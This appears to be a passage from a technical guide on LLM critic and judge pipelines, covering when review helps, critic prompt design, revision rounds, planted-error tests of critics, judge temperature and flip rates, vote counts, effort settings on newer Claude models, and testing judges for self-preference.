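| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% |

For Opus reviewing GPT-5.5, sr is 26/33 and fd is 5/83, so the break-even is about 93%. GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own wrong drafts but only three of Opus's ten. This is consistent with the stronger writer's errors being harder to find, but ten drafts are too few to be sure.

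Opus alone passed 91.4% at $0.23 a task, while GPT-5.5 with Opus as reviewer passed 89.7% at $0.44, so it was better to have Opus write the code than review it. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) found the same pattern in 48 pairs made from 12 open models. Having the stronger model review the weaker one's answers improved on the weaker model's accuracy in 42 pairs, but beat the stronger model's own accuracy in only one. On average, review scored 3.1 points lower than the stronger model alone and cost 2.8 times as much.

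These were mostly small models with reasoning switched off, and the questions were short enough that reviewing an answer took about as much work as writing one. A strong critic makes more sense on long jobs such as Liu's bug fixes, where criticising takes far fewer strong-model tokens than doing the work.

### What the critic sees

The critic needs the task in its original words so that it can catch a misreading in the plan. If it also needs the plan to understand how a part fits into the whole, the prompt should present the plan as something to check.

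Showing the critic the worker's reasoning is riskier, because the critic can copy its mistakes. One question in Zhang and Shrestha's test asks how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B left 31 off its list and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when working alone, but as a reviewer it stated the right limit for the primes, copied Llama's incomplete list and answered 10.

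Across the pairs, when the stronger model could solve a question alone but the draft was wrong, the reviewed answer was right only 40% of the time. Reviewers that saw their own earlier answer instead of another model's kept more than 90% of the answers they had got right alone, so the loss came from seeing the wrong draft rather than from reviewing. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer first, within the same call, didn't help. An independent opinion requires a separate call that leaves out the worker's reasoning.

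Other additions to the prompt can also do harm. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. Those were small, older models, but the result is a good reason to test each item added to a prompt. Test results are the most useful addition, because running the code can reveal faults that neither model would find by reading it.

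### Naming a specific fault

A vague complaint that the work "could be more robust" gives the worker nothing to check and encourages a rewrite. A prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) avoids this by telling the critic to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, to report only specific factual or logical mistakes, and to ignore style. The critic must not write a new answer, and if it finds no mistakes, it replies "No errors found."

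*Catch It Where It Happens*, a 2026 paper on checking mathematics while a model is still writing, gives an example of feedback that only identifies the error. The software reports to the model that a line is wrong because its left side equals −0.193147 and its right side equals 0.140186. It doesn't supply a correct derivation, so the model has to work out the correction.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to help people check code, attached each comment to a quoted passage. In a pipeline, software can confirm that the passage exists before sending the comment on. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critiques with more claims caught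 more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so asking for a longer list of faults tends to raise both s and f.

The critic's standards should also be in the worker's instructions from the start. Huang and colleagues looked at a writing task on which an earlier study had reported large gains from self-correction. That study's feedback prompt contained requirements that its first prompt had left unclear. With a clearer first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, higher than any the earlier study had reached through revision. Self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

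### Who revises

The critic can rewrite the work or send comments back to the worker. Rewriting makes direct use of the stronger model's ability, but it costs more and the critic may replace work that was already right. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read by hand, helpful reviews tended to repair one detail and keep the draft's structure. One harmful review replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed. They didn't count how often reviewers rewrote drafts, so this is only an impression. But their prompt required a full program every time, and they suggest first asking the reviewer whether to change anything. If the reviewer says no, the software should pass the draft on unchanged.

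Leaving revision to the worker has the opposite weakness, because good criticism often fails to change the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner, a worker and a reviewer on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. The reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, but a correct and useful warning changed the next answer in only 34% of cases. The pipeline also kept 92% of the right answers that the reviewer wrongly flagged.

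In another design, three copies of the model discussed a shared draft and all had to approve it. Useful criticism changed the answer 93.5% of the time, but the copies kept only 71% of the correct answers that had been wrongly flagged. This design solved 89.2% of the problems, compared with 85.2% for the pipeline, and used about 50% more tokens. Making the worker more responsive raises both r and d, so it helps only if the warnings are reliable enough.

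Requiring the worker to acknowledge each criticism lowered final accuracy to 82.5%, and useful criticism changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, apparently because the worker could acknowledge a point and keep its answer anyway. It's better for the software to compare the two versions of the answer and check whether the passage named in the criticism has changed.

A system can also skip revision and choose between two independent answers. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to pick between the weak model's answer and the strong one's. The classifier was 4.2 points more accurate than having the strong model review the weak one, at about 70% of the cost, but it needs known answers for training. Choosing whichever answer had the higher average token probability was 3.7 points worse than using the strong model alone.

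### How many rounds, and what ends the loop

If the critic reviews every answer in each round and the rates stay constant, applying the formula repeatedly moves accuracy towards the break-even value from either side. Workers who start at 60% rise to 70.4%, 76.5% and then 80.2%, while those who start at 90% fall to 88.1% and then 87.0%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same assumption to derive an upper limit on what repeated self-correction can achieve.

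A loop that stops working on an answer once the critic approves it can do much better. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 answers start right. In the first round, the critic approves 720 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which become final, and flags the other 250. After revision, 161 of the flagged answers are right, making 881 right in total. Only 64% of the revised answers are right, which is well below the break-even, so a second round on those alone raises the total to about 902. With no limit on rounds, the total would approach 922.

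That calculation assumes that the critic's second verdict doesn't depend on its first. A real critic often repeats the same false alarm, and over many rounds the work may come to suit the critic without improving. The measured gains also stop quickly. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) rarely found a clear rise in accuracy after the first or second round. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek had corrected 20% of its errors after one round and hardly improved after that, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%.

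Two or three rounds is a reasonable starting limit, which the builder can adjust once the logs show how many answers each round repairs and how many it spoils. The loop should also end early if a revision changes nothing or the critic repeats a complaint that the worker has already addressed. Work that reaches the limit without approval should be labelled as unapproved so that a person or another model can look at it.

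### ODSA, a worked design

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, describe a pipeline that puts several of these choices together. The planner never solves the problem. It can take three actions:

- Discover: ask a new worker to solve the problem by an approach that the planner names.
- Compare: give a worker several earlier solutions and ask for one answer, which may be new.
- Accept: propose a solution as final and send it to a verifier.

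The verifier sees only the problem and the proposed solution. If the question has a short answer, it sees that answer without the steps behind it. The prompt tells the verifier to assume that the answer is wrong and try to refute it by checking every condition, looking for a counterexample and testing extreme cases. If the verifier can't refute the answer, it must also solve the problem to confirm it, and the loop ends. If it can, it gives its own answer, which is added to the list of candidates but doesn't automatically replace the first. The planner's instructions describe an objection from the verifier as "a rival opinion to test, never proof."

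The planner can make up to 20 worker calls, and the count resets whenever the verifier objects. It can propose at most five answers, and the software accepts the fifth without checking it, so an overly strict verifier can't keep the loop running forever.

Across three models, ODSA beat a single call by 4.7 to 18.0 points on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and by 0.6 to 14.0 points on 50 programming problems. It cost 9 to 22 times as much as a single call. One round of ordinary self-criticism, in which the critic read the draft's full reasoning, lowered accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark.

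There is little evidence that the verifier produces the gain. Removing it lowered accuracy on the exam questions by 4.0 points for one model and 3.3 for another, but raised it by 3.3 for the third. All three changes were within the variation between runs. Removing the verifier also cut the cost by a quarter to a half. About half to three quarters of the final answers came from comparisons, and at most 12% from the verifier. Meng and Zhang didn't test a verifier that could see the reasoning, so ODSA can't show whether hiding the reasoning helped.

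In each run, one model played every role, so only part of the setup carries over to a strong model supervising weak workers. Separate calls, a limited set of actions and fixed budgets carry over unchanged. The low weight on objections does not, because a verifier that disagrees with a worker is more likely to be right when it is the stronger model than when the two are equal. A builder would need to measure how much more likely on tasks with known answers.

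In ODSA, the rule that the planner never solves problems wastes no ability, because the workers are as capable as the planner. Weak workers may never produce a right answer to choose, so the strong model should be available as a worker for problems on which the others keep failing. If a strong verifier has to solve each problem before approving an answer, the pipeline already generates the strong model's own solution. On tasks where an answer is easy to check, the builder can drop the instruction to solve the problem first.

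### Measuring the critic with planted errors

To measure s and f, a builder can mix work that contains known errors with work known to be correct:

1. Take 200 pieces of work that people or tests have confirmed as right.
2. Insert one error into each of 100 pieces, and record where it is and why it's wrong.
3. Shuffle all 200 and give them to the critic with its usual prompt, without saying how many contain errors.
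4. Count a planted error as caught only if the critic names that error. The share caught is s.
5. Count how many of the 100 unaltered pieces the critic flags. That share is f.
6. Have the pipeline revise everything the critic flagged, and score the results against the known answers. This gives r and d.

If the test gives s = 0.7 and f = 0.2, the standard errors are about 4.6 and 4 percentage points. A test this precise can reveal a poor critic but can't separate two similar prompts. Critics for workers near the break-even point most need a larger test.

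CriticGPT's developers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, on a large scale. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in review. To keep the test from being too easy, they also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from the errors models make naturally.

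A builder should therefore also test the critic on real wrong answers from the pipeline's own workers, because the results can change whether the critic is worth using. If s is 0.7 on planted errors but 0.5 on real ones, the break-even in the invented example drops from 85% to 81%, and workers that start at 80% gain almost nothing.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who checked the report found a serious fault 24% of the time. Someone should read a sample of the flagged "clean" pieces before calculating f.

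The same test shows what a harsher prompt does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton added three lines to a judge's prompt, including "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator." The judge's average scores fell on most criteria and became more spread out. There were no known answers to compare against, so there's no way to tell how many of the lower scores were deserved.

Suppose that the critic in the invented example has two other prompts. A cautious one allows only faults that the critic can demonstrate, with s = 0.5 and f = 0.05. A harsh one has s = 0.85 and f = 0.4. If d and r stay at 0.3 and 0.5, accuracy after one round is:

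| Prompt | Workers at 60% | Workers at 80% | Workers at 90% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69.1% | 83.8% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Original | 70.4% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 85% |
| Harsh | 69.8% | 78.9% | 83.5% | 78% |

The harsh prompt catches the most errors but is never the best of the three here. It would beat the original only for workers that score below about 56%. Nowicki and Bhat's rule that an overly strict judge does no harm beyond adding an extra round therefore holds only if the worker leaves correct work alone when the critic wrongly faults it (d close to zero).

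## Choosing the judge's temperature, and judging without one

A judge can accept a piece of work on one call and reject it on the next, even though the work and the prompt are the same. Temperature controls part of this variation, and the usual advice is to set it to 0. That makes verdicts more consistent but not more accurate, and several of the newest models no longer let users set a temperature.

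### What temperature does to a verdict

Before a model outputs a verdict, it computes a raw score for each possible one. If verdict i has the raw score a_i and the temperature is T, the chance that the model outputs verdict i is

p_i = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the possible verdicts. A small T stretches the gaps between the raw scores, so the leading verdict takes nearly all the probability. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and the software simply picks the verdict with the highest raw score.

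With two possible verdicts, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is the ratio at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. If a judge accepts an answer 60% of the time at T = 1, the ratio is 1.5. At T = 0.5 the ratio becomes 1.5², or 2.25, so the judge accepts the answer 69% of the time. The table compares this close case with a clearer one.

| Temperature | Close call | Clear call | Two calls disagree on the close call |
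|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 75% | 49% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 100% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0.1 both answers get the same verdict almost every time, so repeating the call no longer reveals which one was close.

Temperature also never changes which verdict is most likely. If the 60% verdict is wrong, lowering T to 0 makes the judge wrong every time. In the invented set of 1,000 tasks, T = 0 has the same effect on the 200 wrong answers as a very large number of votes at T = 1. The judge rejects the 100 it used to accept 30% of the time and accepts the 100 it used to accept 90% of the time. When a judge outputs only a verdict, voting therefore takes many calls to get what temperature 0 gives in one.

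Position bias also persists at a low temperature. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a small Qwen3 judge gave conflicting verdicts on 37.9% of the harder pairs when the two answers were swapped, both at a temperature of 0.1 and at 0.9.

### When the judge reasons before its verdict

The calculation above breaks down if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then affects every token of the reasoning as well. The chance of a verdict v becomes a sum over all the lines of reasoning z that the judge might write:

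Pr(v) = Σ_z Pr(z) × Pr(v given z)

The judge's verdict is usually almost settled by the time its reasoning ends, so most of the randomness comes from which line of reasoning it follows. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely next token at each step, but the resulting line of reasoning may not lead to the verdict that most lines would reach.

Suppose that at T = 1 a judge starts by checking the format 40% of the time, the arithmetic 35% of the time and the sources 25% of the time. If it starts with the format, it accepts the answer. If it starts with the arithmetic or the sources, it finds a fault and rejects the answer, so it rejects 60% of the time overall. If temperature affects only the choice of starting point, the chance of rejection falls to 54% at T = 0.5 and 21% at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the judge always starts with the format and accepts the answer, whereas a majority vote at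 T = 1 would usually reject it.

### Agreement and consistency at six temperatures

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the question so far in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 500 questions with two answers each, six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0, and ten repeats per setting. The two main judges were open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each compared pairs of answers, scored single answers and judged using a reference, with and without written reasoning.

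Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. Consistency is the share of pairs of consecutive repeats (the first and second, the second and third, and so on) that give the same verdict. Unreadable verdicts are those the software couldn't parse. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for the 350 MT-Bench questions, which have human labels.

| Judge and method | Agreement at 0.01 / 1.0 / 3.0 | Consistency at 0.01 / 1.0 / 3.0 | Unreadable at 3.0 |
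|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, pairs, verdict only | 59 / 59 / 58 | 100 / 99 / 93 | 0 |
| Gemma, single answers, reasoning first | 48 / 48 / 47 | 94 / 82 / 63 | 1 |
| Qwen, pairs, verdict only | 61 / 62 / 59 | 98 / 96 / 84 | 7 |
| Qwen, with reference, reasoning first | 58 / 57 / 45 | 90 / 84 / 55 | 37 |

At temperatures between 0.01 and 1.0, agreement with the human labels varied by no more than two points in any of the twelve combinations of judge and method, while consistency fell by up to 12 points. At 3.0, Gemma's results hardly changed when it compared pairs, but Qwen's agreement fell sharply when it had to reason first. The agreement formula counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, so much of Qwen's drop reflects formatting failures rather than worse judging.

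The other 150 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels for these questions after being shown the correct option, so the agreement measured is with another model. Agreement changed by at most four points between temperatures of 0.01 and 1.0 in eleven of the twelve combinations, and by six in the other.

Li and colleagues report inconsistent totals for the calls they made. The design they describe needs 180,000 calls per judge, or 360,000 for two judges, but they give a total of 480,000 in one place and more than a million in another. Extra models used in side experiments may explain the difference. The inconsistency doesn't affect the percentages, but it makes it harder to check what each average includes.

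Low temperature didn't guarantee a usable verdict either. When Qwen compared MMLU-Pro answers with reasoning first, 25% of its verdicts were unreadable even at a temperature of 0.01. A pipeline that treats an unreadable verdict as a rejection would send a quarter of that work back for no reason, so the software should record these failures separately and ask again.

Li and colleagues suggest, from reading individual replies, that a judge run at a high temperature considers more aspects of an answer, and they propose pairing one with a low-temperature model that cleans up the format. They didn't test that design, and their agreement figures give little reason to expect better verdicts from it. Earlier advice to tune the temperature for each judge looks equally weak. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) found that the most reliable setting varied by model and task, but this may well be noise,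 since one small judge's reliability on MT-Bench went from 0.48 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.62 at 0.75 and back to 0.46 at 1.

Scores behave much as verdicts do. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. The typical spread of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average of the five scores ranked the answers equally well at every temperature, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 with their known levels. However, those levels were far apart, which made the answers easier to rank, and a pipeline that compares a single score with a threshold has no averaging to reduce the spread.

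### Flip rates and what they count

Papers define the flip rate in different ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses

flip rate = 1 − (number of calls giving the commonest verdict) / (total calls)

for each item and then averages over the items. Li and colleagues' consistency score instead depends on how often two successive calls disagree. If a judge gives the commonest of two verdicts with probability m, Yagubyan's flip rate is 1 − m, but two calls disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). For m = 0.86, those figures are 14% and 24%.

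Suppose a builder judges 100 items five times each. On 80 items all five verdicts match, on 12 they split four to one, and on 8 they split three to two. Yagubyan's flip rate is 5.6%, the chance that two verdicts on the same item disagree is 9.6%, and the share of items with any disagreement is 20%. These figures all describe the same judge, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its formula.

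For a pipeline, the chance that two calls disagree is the easiest measure to interpret. If it is 9.6%, judging the 1,000 invented tasks a second time would change about 96 verdicts. Many of these changes would cancel out, typically moving the number accepted by only about ten, so the acceptance rate can look steady even when many individual verdicts change.

Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because a few pairs accounted for most of the flips. Eight of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20% for each judge. At temperature 0, with ten calls per pair, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

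Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers, but position bias could also explain some of them. The study shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so a judge that always picks the first answer would change its winner about half the time, even with no randomness in its output. GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% on one item at temperature 0, which is what position bias would produce. A builder can distinguish the two causes by keeping the order fixed while measuring noise and testing the swap separately.

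The verdicts also depended on the prompt's wording, which no choice of temperature would have revealed. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt for ten of the questions without changing what it asked for, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Even with the order fixed, temperature 0 doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable. A server that groups requests differently may add the same numbers in a different order, and because computers round as they calculate, the results differ slightly. That difference is enough to change which token the model picks when the top two raw scores are nearly equal. When a judge reasons first, one changed token near the start can change the rest of its reasoning.

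*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some judges changed which answer they preferred between repeated runs, even at temperature 0. It notes that such a change may mean the judge finds the two answers about equally safe. Repeating the call is one way to identify these near-ties.

The consequences are larger when a single verdict decides whether something passes. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool never set its grader's temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied, and on some borderline items up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem, but even when Tamba allowed only the most likely token at every step, one or two of seven borderline items still gave different results. Those seven items are weak evidence of how often ordinary items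 flip, but borderline items are where a pass or fail is most likely to be an accident.

### How many votes to take

The usual remedy for noise is to ask the judge several times and take the majority. On average in Yagubyan's data, one call matched the majority of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time. The majority of three calls was enough to reach about 90%, and eleven calls were enough for 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%.

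"Correct" here means agreeing with the judge's own majority, which may itself be wrong. The last few items need so many calls because extra votes help slowly when the verdict is close. Three votes are usually enough when each call gives the leading verdict 90% of the time. If each call gives it only 60% of the time, the majority of three independent calls gives it 65% of the time, the majority of 11 gives it 75% and the majority of 51 gives it 93%. A split among the first few votes already shows that the case is close, and a test or a person will usually settle it more cheaply than another 40 calls.

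To get a majority of three, the software can call the judge twice and make a third call only if the first two verdicts differ. The result is always the same as if it had made all three calls. With the 9.6% disagreement in the example above, this averages about 2.1 calls per item.

A builder who cares most about keeping bad work out can require every vote to accept. Unlike a majority vote, which preserves the judge's overall leaning, a unanimous vote makes the judge stricter. Suppose the judge in the invented example accepts each of the 800 right answers 95% of the time. With one call, it accepts on average 760 right answers and 120 wrong ones. If all three of three calls must accept, it passes about 686 right answers and 76 wrong ones. The unanimous vote therefore blocks 44 more wrong answers and 74 more right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a rejection.

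### Severity in an essay-scoring audit

Repeated votes can't correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient. Sunkavalli (2026) measured this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any data. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A judge's severity is the gap between its average score and the human average for the same essays.

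The most lenient of the twelve judges scored the essays 30 points above the human average, and the harshest scored them 189 points below it. Yet the correlation with human scores was similar for every judge, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a builder who picks a judge by correlation alone won't notice how harsh or lenient it is.

Lowering the judge's temperature from 0.7 to 0 hardly changed average scores, which moved by at most 9 points in 1,000 for the eleven judges that Sunkavalli tested at both settings. But sampling still caused much of the variation between repeats, from 38% to all of it depending on the judge. The study had planned the temperature 0 comparison only for the six cheapest judges and added the other five later, but the result was the same for all eleven.

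These judges were already fairly consistent. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of the twelve needed only one call to reach a common standard of reliability, and the other three needed two. More calls would have made the scores more precise without correcting their bias. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores would have passed them. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-marked essays cut that share to 10%, but raised the share of essays it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

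The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that mark practice essays, with one score per essay. This affects how harsh each judge looks compared with people, but not the 219-point range between the judges, because they all scored the same essays.

### Whether to switch sampling off

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) argue in *Rating Roulette* that temperature 0 makes judges agree less with people. It may therefore not be a safe default on models that accept it, despite its small effect on accuracy. They asked three open models whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones) in percent. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across three runs.

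| Judge | One call | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Switching sampling off lowered the score by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no more than the usual difference between runs. All three scores fell, but three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. These results and Li and colleagues' nearly flat agreement figures are only weak evidence that a single call at temperature 0 does any harm.

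The gain from voting is more convincing, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the majority vote of three runs did better than the best single run. Both are reasoning models, so the gain fits the explanation that a vote combines several lines of reasoning while temperature 0 follows only one. A builder who can make three calls on difficult items therefore has a reason to leave sampling on, though one who makes a single call loses little by setting the temperature to 0.

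Another approach uses the judge's uncertainty directly. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score, but the usual output shows only one of them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, propose the mean of the whole distribution:

mean score = Σ_k k × Pr(score = k)

Suppose the judge's most likely score for each of two drafts is 8, with a probability of 50%. For the first draft, the remaining probability is 30% on 7 and 20% on 5. For the second, it is 30% on 9 and 20% on 7. At temperature 0 both drafts score 8, but their mean scores are 7.1 and 8.1, so the second is clearly ahead.

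The mean beat the single most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers separately and without written reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly four points of that gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were tied for 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right, whereas the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, the gain was less than a point.

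The method works less well when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the judge has usually settled on one score by the time it finishes. When GPT-4o scored single answers, reasoning before scoring cut the spread of the distribution by more than half. The method also requires token probabilities, which not every provider returns. Wang and colleagues tested it only on GPT-4o and small open models from 2024. With a current reasoning model, a builder can approximate the mean by averaging the scores from several complete calls, which costs more but also averages over differences in the reasoning. Neither version corrects a judge that scores too harshly or too leniently overall.

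### Models that don't accept a temperature

Anthropic's migration guide states that setting temperature to anything other than the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5. As worded, the rule also covers Opus 5.5, which came out after Opus 5. The same restriction applies to Sonnet 5. The guide recommends leaving the setting out and steering the model through its prompt, and notes that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Most of Anthropic's client libraries still define the setting, so a program that uses it can pass its automatic checks and fail only when it sends a request.

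OpenAI's interface accepted temperatures of 0 and 1 for the two small models in Yagubyan's study, but both models are old, and the rules for temperature can differ between models from the same company. Before relying on a temperature setting, a builder should look up the rules for the exact model and send a test request.

A request can succeed even when one of its settings has no effect. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores temperature for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its own effort setting for Claude models, though another of its settings did control effort. A builder could have used the ignored setting to compare "low effort" and "high effort" judges without realising that both ran at the same effort.

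The effort setting controls how much a reasoning model thinks before it answers, and on these models it is the main control left besides the prompt. More thinking may make a judge more accurate or thorough, but it can't replace a temperature setting, because the model still samples its output and the verdict can change from call to call.

If effort is left unset, switching the judge from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also lowers its effort level, because the default is high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Setting both to high doesn't make them equivalent, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level.

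Suppose the old judge at high effort accepts 80 of the 200 wrong answers in the invented set, and the new one at medium accepts 100. A one-line update would then let 20 more errors through the pipeline. The real difference could go the other way, since a newer model may judge better with less thinking. Li, Yagubyan and Sunkavalli all varied temperature rather than effort, so their results don't show how large the difference would be. Anthropic advises testing the effort levels afresh on each new model and warns that the highest level can lead to overthinking on simple tasks.

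Two further changes can prevent a judge from returning a verdict. The limit on output tokens covers the thinking as well as the reply, so a judge that thinks for longer may reach the limit before it decides. Opus 5.5 also rejects requests that force the model to call a particular tool, which will break any judge that uses a forced tool call to return its verdict. Anthropic's replacements include structured outputs, which make the reply follow a fixed format.

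Updates can make a judge harsher or more lenient even when the settings stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores changed in all five. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, they fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched models between two year groups would have seen a large drop in scores even if the essays were equally good. All the calls went through one hosting platform, so changes in how it ran the models may have contributed, but such changes could affect a pipeline too. One of the twelve judges also became unavailable partway through the study.

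### Giving the workers a separate temperature

The reasons for a steady judge don't apply to workers. If several workers attempt a task and the judge picks the best attempt, identical attempts waste money. In the invented set, if a temperature of 0 made all six attempts nearly the same, the number of tasks with at least one right answer would stay close to 800 instead of rising to about 897.

More variation also produces more bad drafts, so it helps only when a later step can tell the good drafts from the bad. Randomness is of little use in a worker that makes one attempt or fills in a fixed form. If every role in a program shares one configuration, a change meant for the judge will also affect the workers, so each role should have its own settings.

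Some worker behaviour becomes less dependable as the temperature rises. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether small open models refused harmful requests when asked repeatedly. Their decisions flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. Ten attempts at a borderline request are therefore more likely than one to include a draft the worker should have refused to write, and a judge that rates only quality might pick it.

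If the workers' model doesn't accept a temperature setting, the planner can get varied drafts by prompting for different approaches, as Meng and Zhang's planner did. This may work better than raising the temperature, which often changes a draft's wording more than its method.

### A procedure for steadier verdicts

1. **Set and record everything that can change the judge.** Log the exact model version, effort level, temperature if the model accepts one, prompt, rubric, output limit and hosting service with each verdict. Compare the number of thinking tokens at low and high effort to confirm that the setting takes effect.
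2. **Repeat a sample.** Draw 100 items at random from the pipeline's real work and judge each five times, keeping the order of the answers fixed. This takes 500 calls.
3. **Report the flip rate with its formula.** With splits like those in the example above, the chance that two calls disagree is 9.6%, with a standard error of about two points. Count unreadable and missing verdicts separately.
4. **Read the items that split.** If many of them turn on one criterion, rewrite it so that the judge has something definite to check, then repeat the sample. Clearer wording may remove disagreements that would otherwise need votes on every task.
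5. **Vote on close cases only.** If the judge gives scores, ask again when a score falls near the threshold. In Yagubyan's data, a single score on a ten-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, but each judge needs its own figure. Stop after five votes, and send three-to-two splits to a test, a person or a different model.
6. **Keep a fixed set of items for comparison.** Judge them again whenever the model, effort level or prompt changes, and on a schedule in case the provider changes something unannounced. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions, but the smallest, 19 points in 1,000, needed about 100. If the items also have known answers, the same run can show whether the new judge is more accurate or only different.

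## Testing whether the judge favours its own work

A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still favour text it wrote itself. This can happen whenever the strong model both produces and grades work. For example, it may rewrite a worker's draft as critic and then, as judge, choose between the draft and the rewrite. It may also attempt a task that the workers keep failing and compare its own answer with theirs. A related problem is family-level preference, where the judge wrote none of the candidates but favours one from a worker in its own model family. For example, Claude Opus might favour a draft from Claude Haiku over one from GPT-5-mini.

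A strong model's rewrite is often better than the draft, so a judge that mostly picks its own work may be right. Self-preference does harm when the judge picks its own answer even though the other one is better, because the pipeline has then used extra compute on a rewrite that made the work worse.

### Separating favouritism from quality

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge summaries of news articles. They reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. But a model that writes better summaries than its rival should prefer its own, and early tests like this one didn't separate favouritism from merit.

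Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, dealt with this by subtracting a reference judgment. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge) is

DBG = share of comparisons that the judge awards to its own answers − share that the reference awards to them

The reference was the majority verdict of three other models, which agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons. Subtracting the reference's rate from the judge's can change the conclusion about favouritism. The reference preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to a rival's in 54.5% of comparisons, while Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own in 52.3%, a rate that would suggest mild favouritism if taken alone.

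The DBG score can hide harmful choices, because the judge may also undervalue its own good answers. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, h the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and m the chance that it picks its own when that answer is better. Then

DBG = (1 − a)h − a(1 − m)

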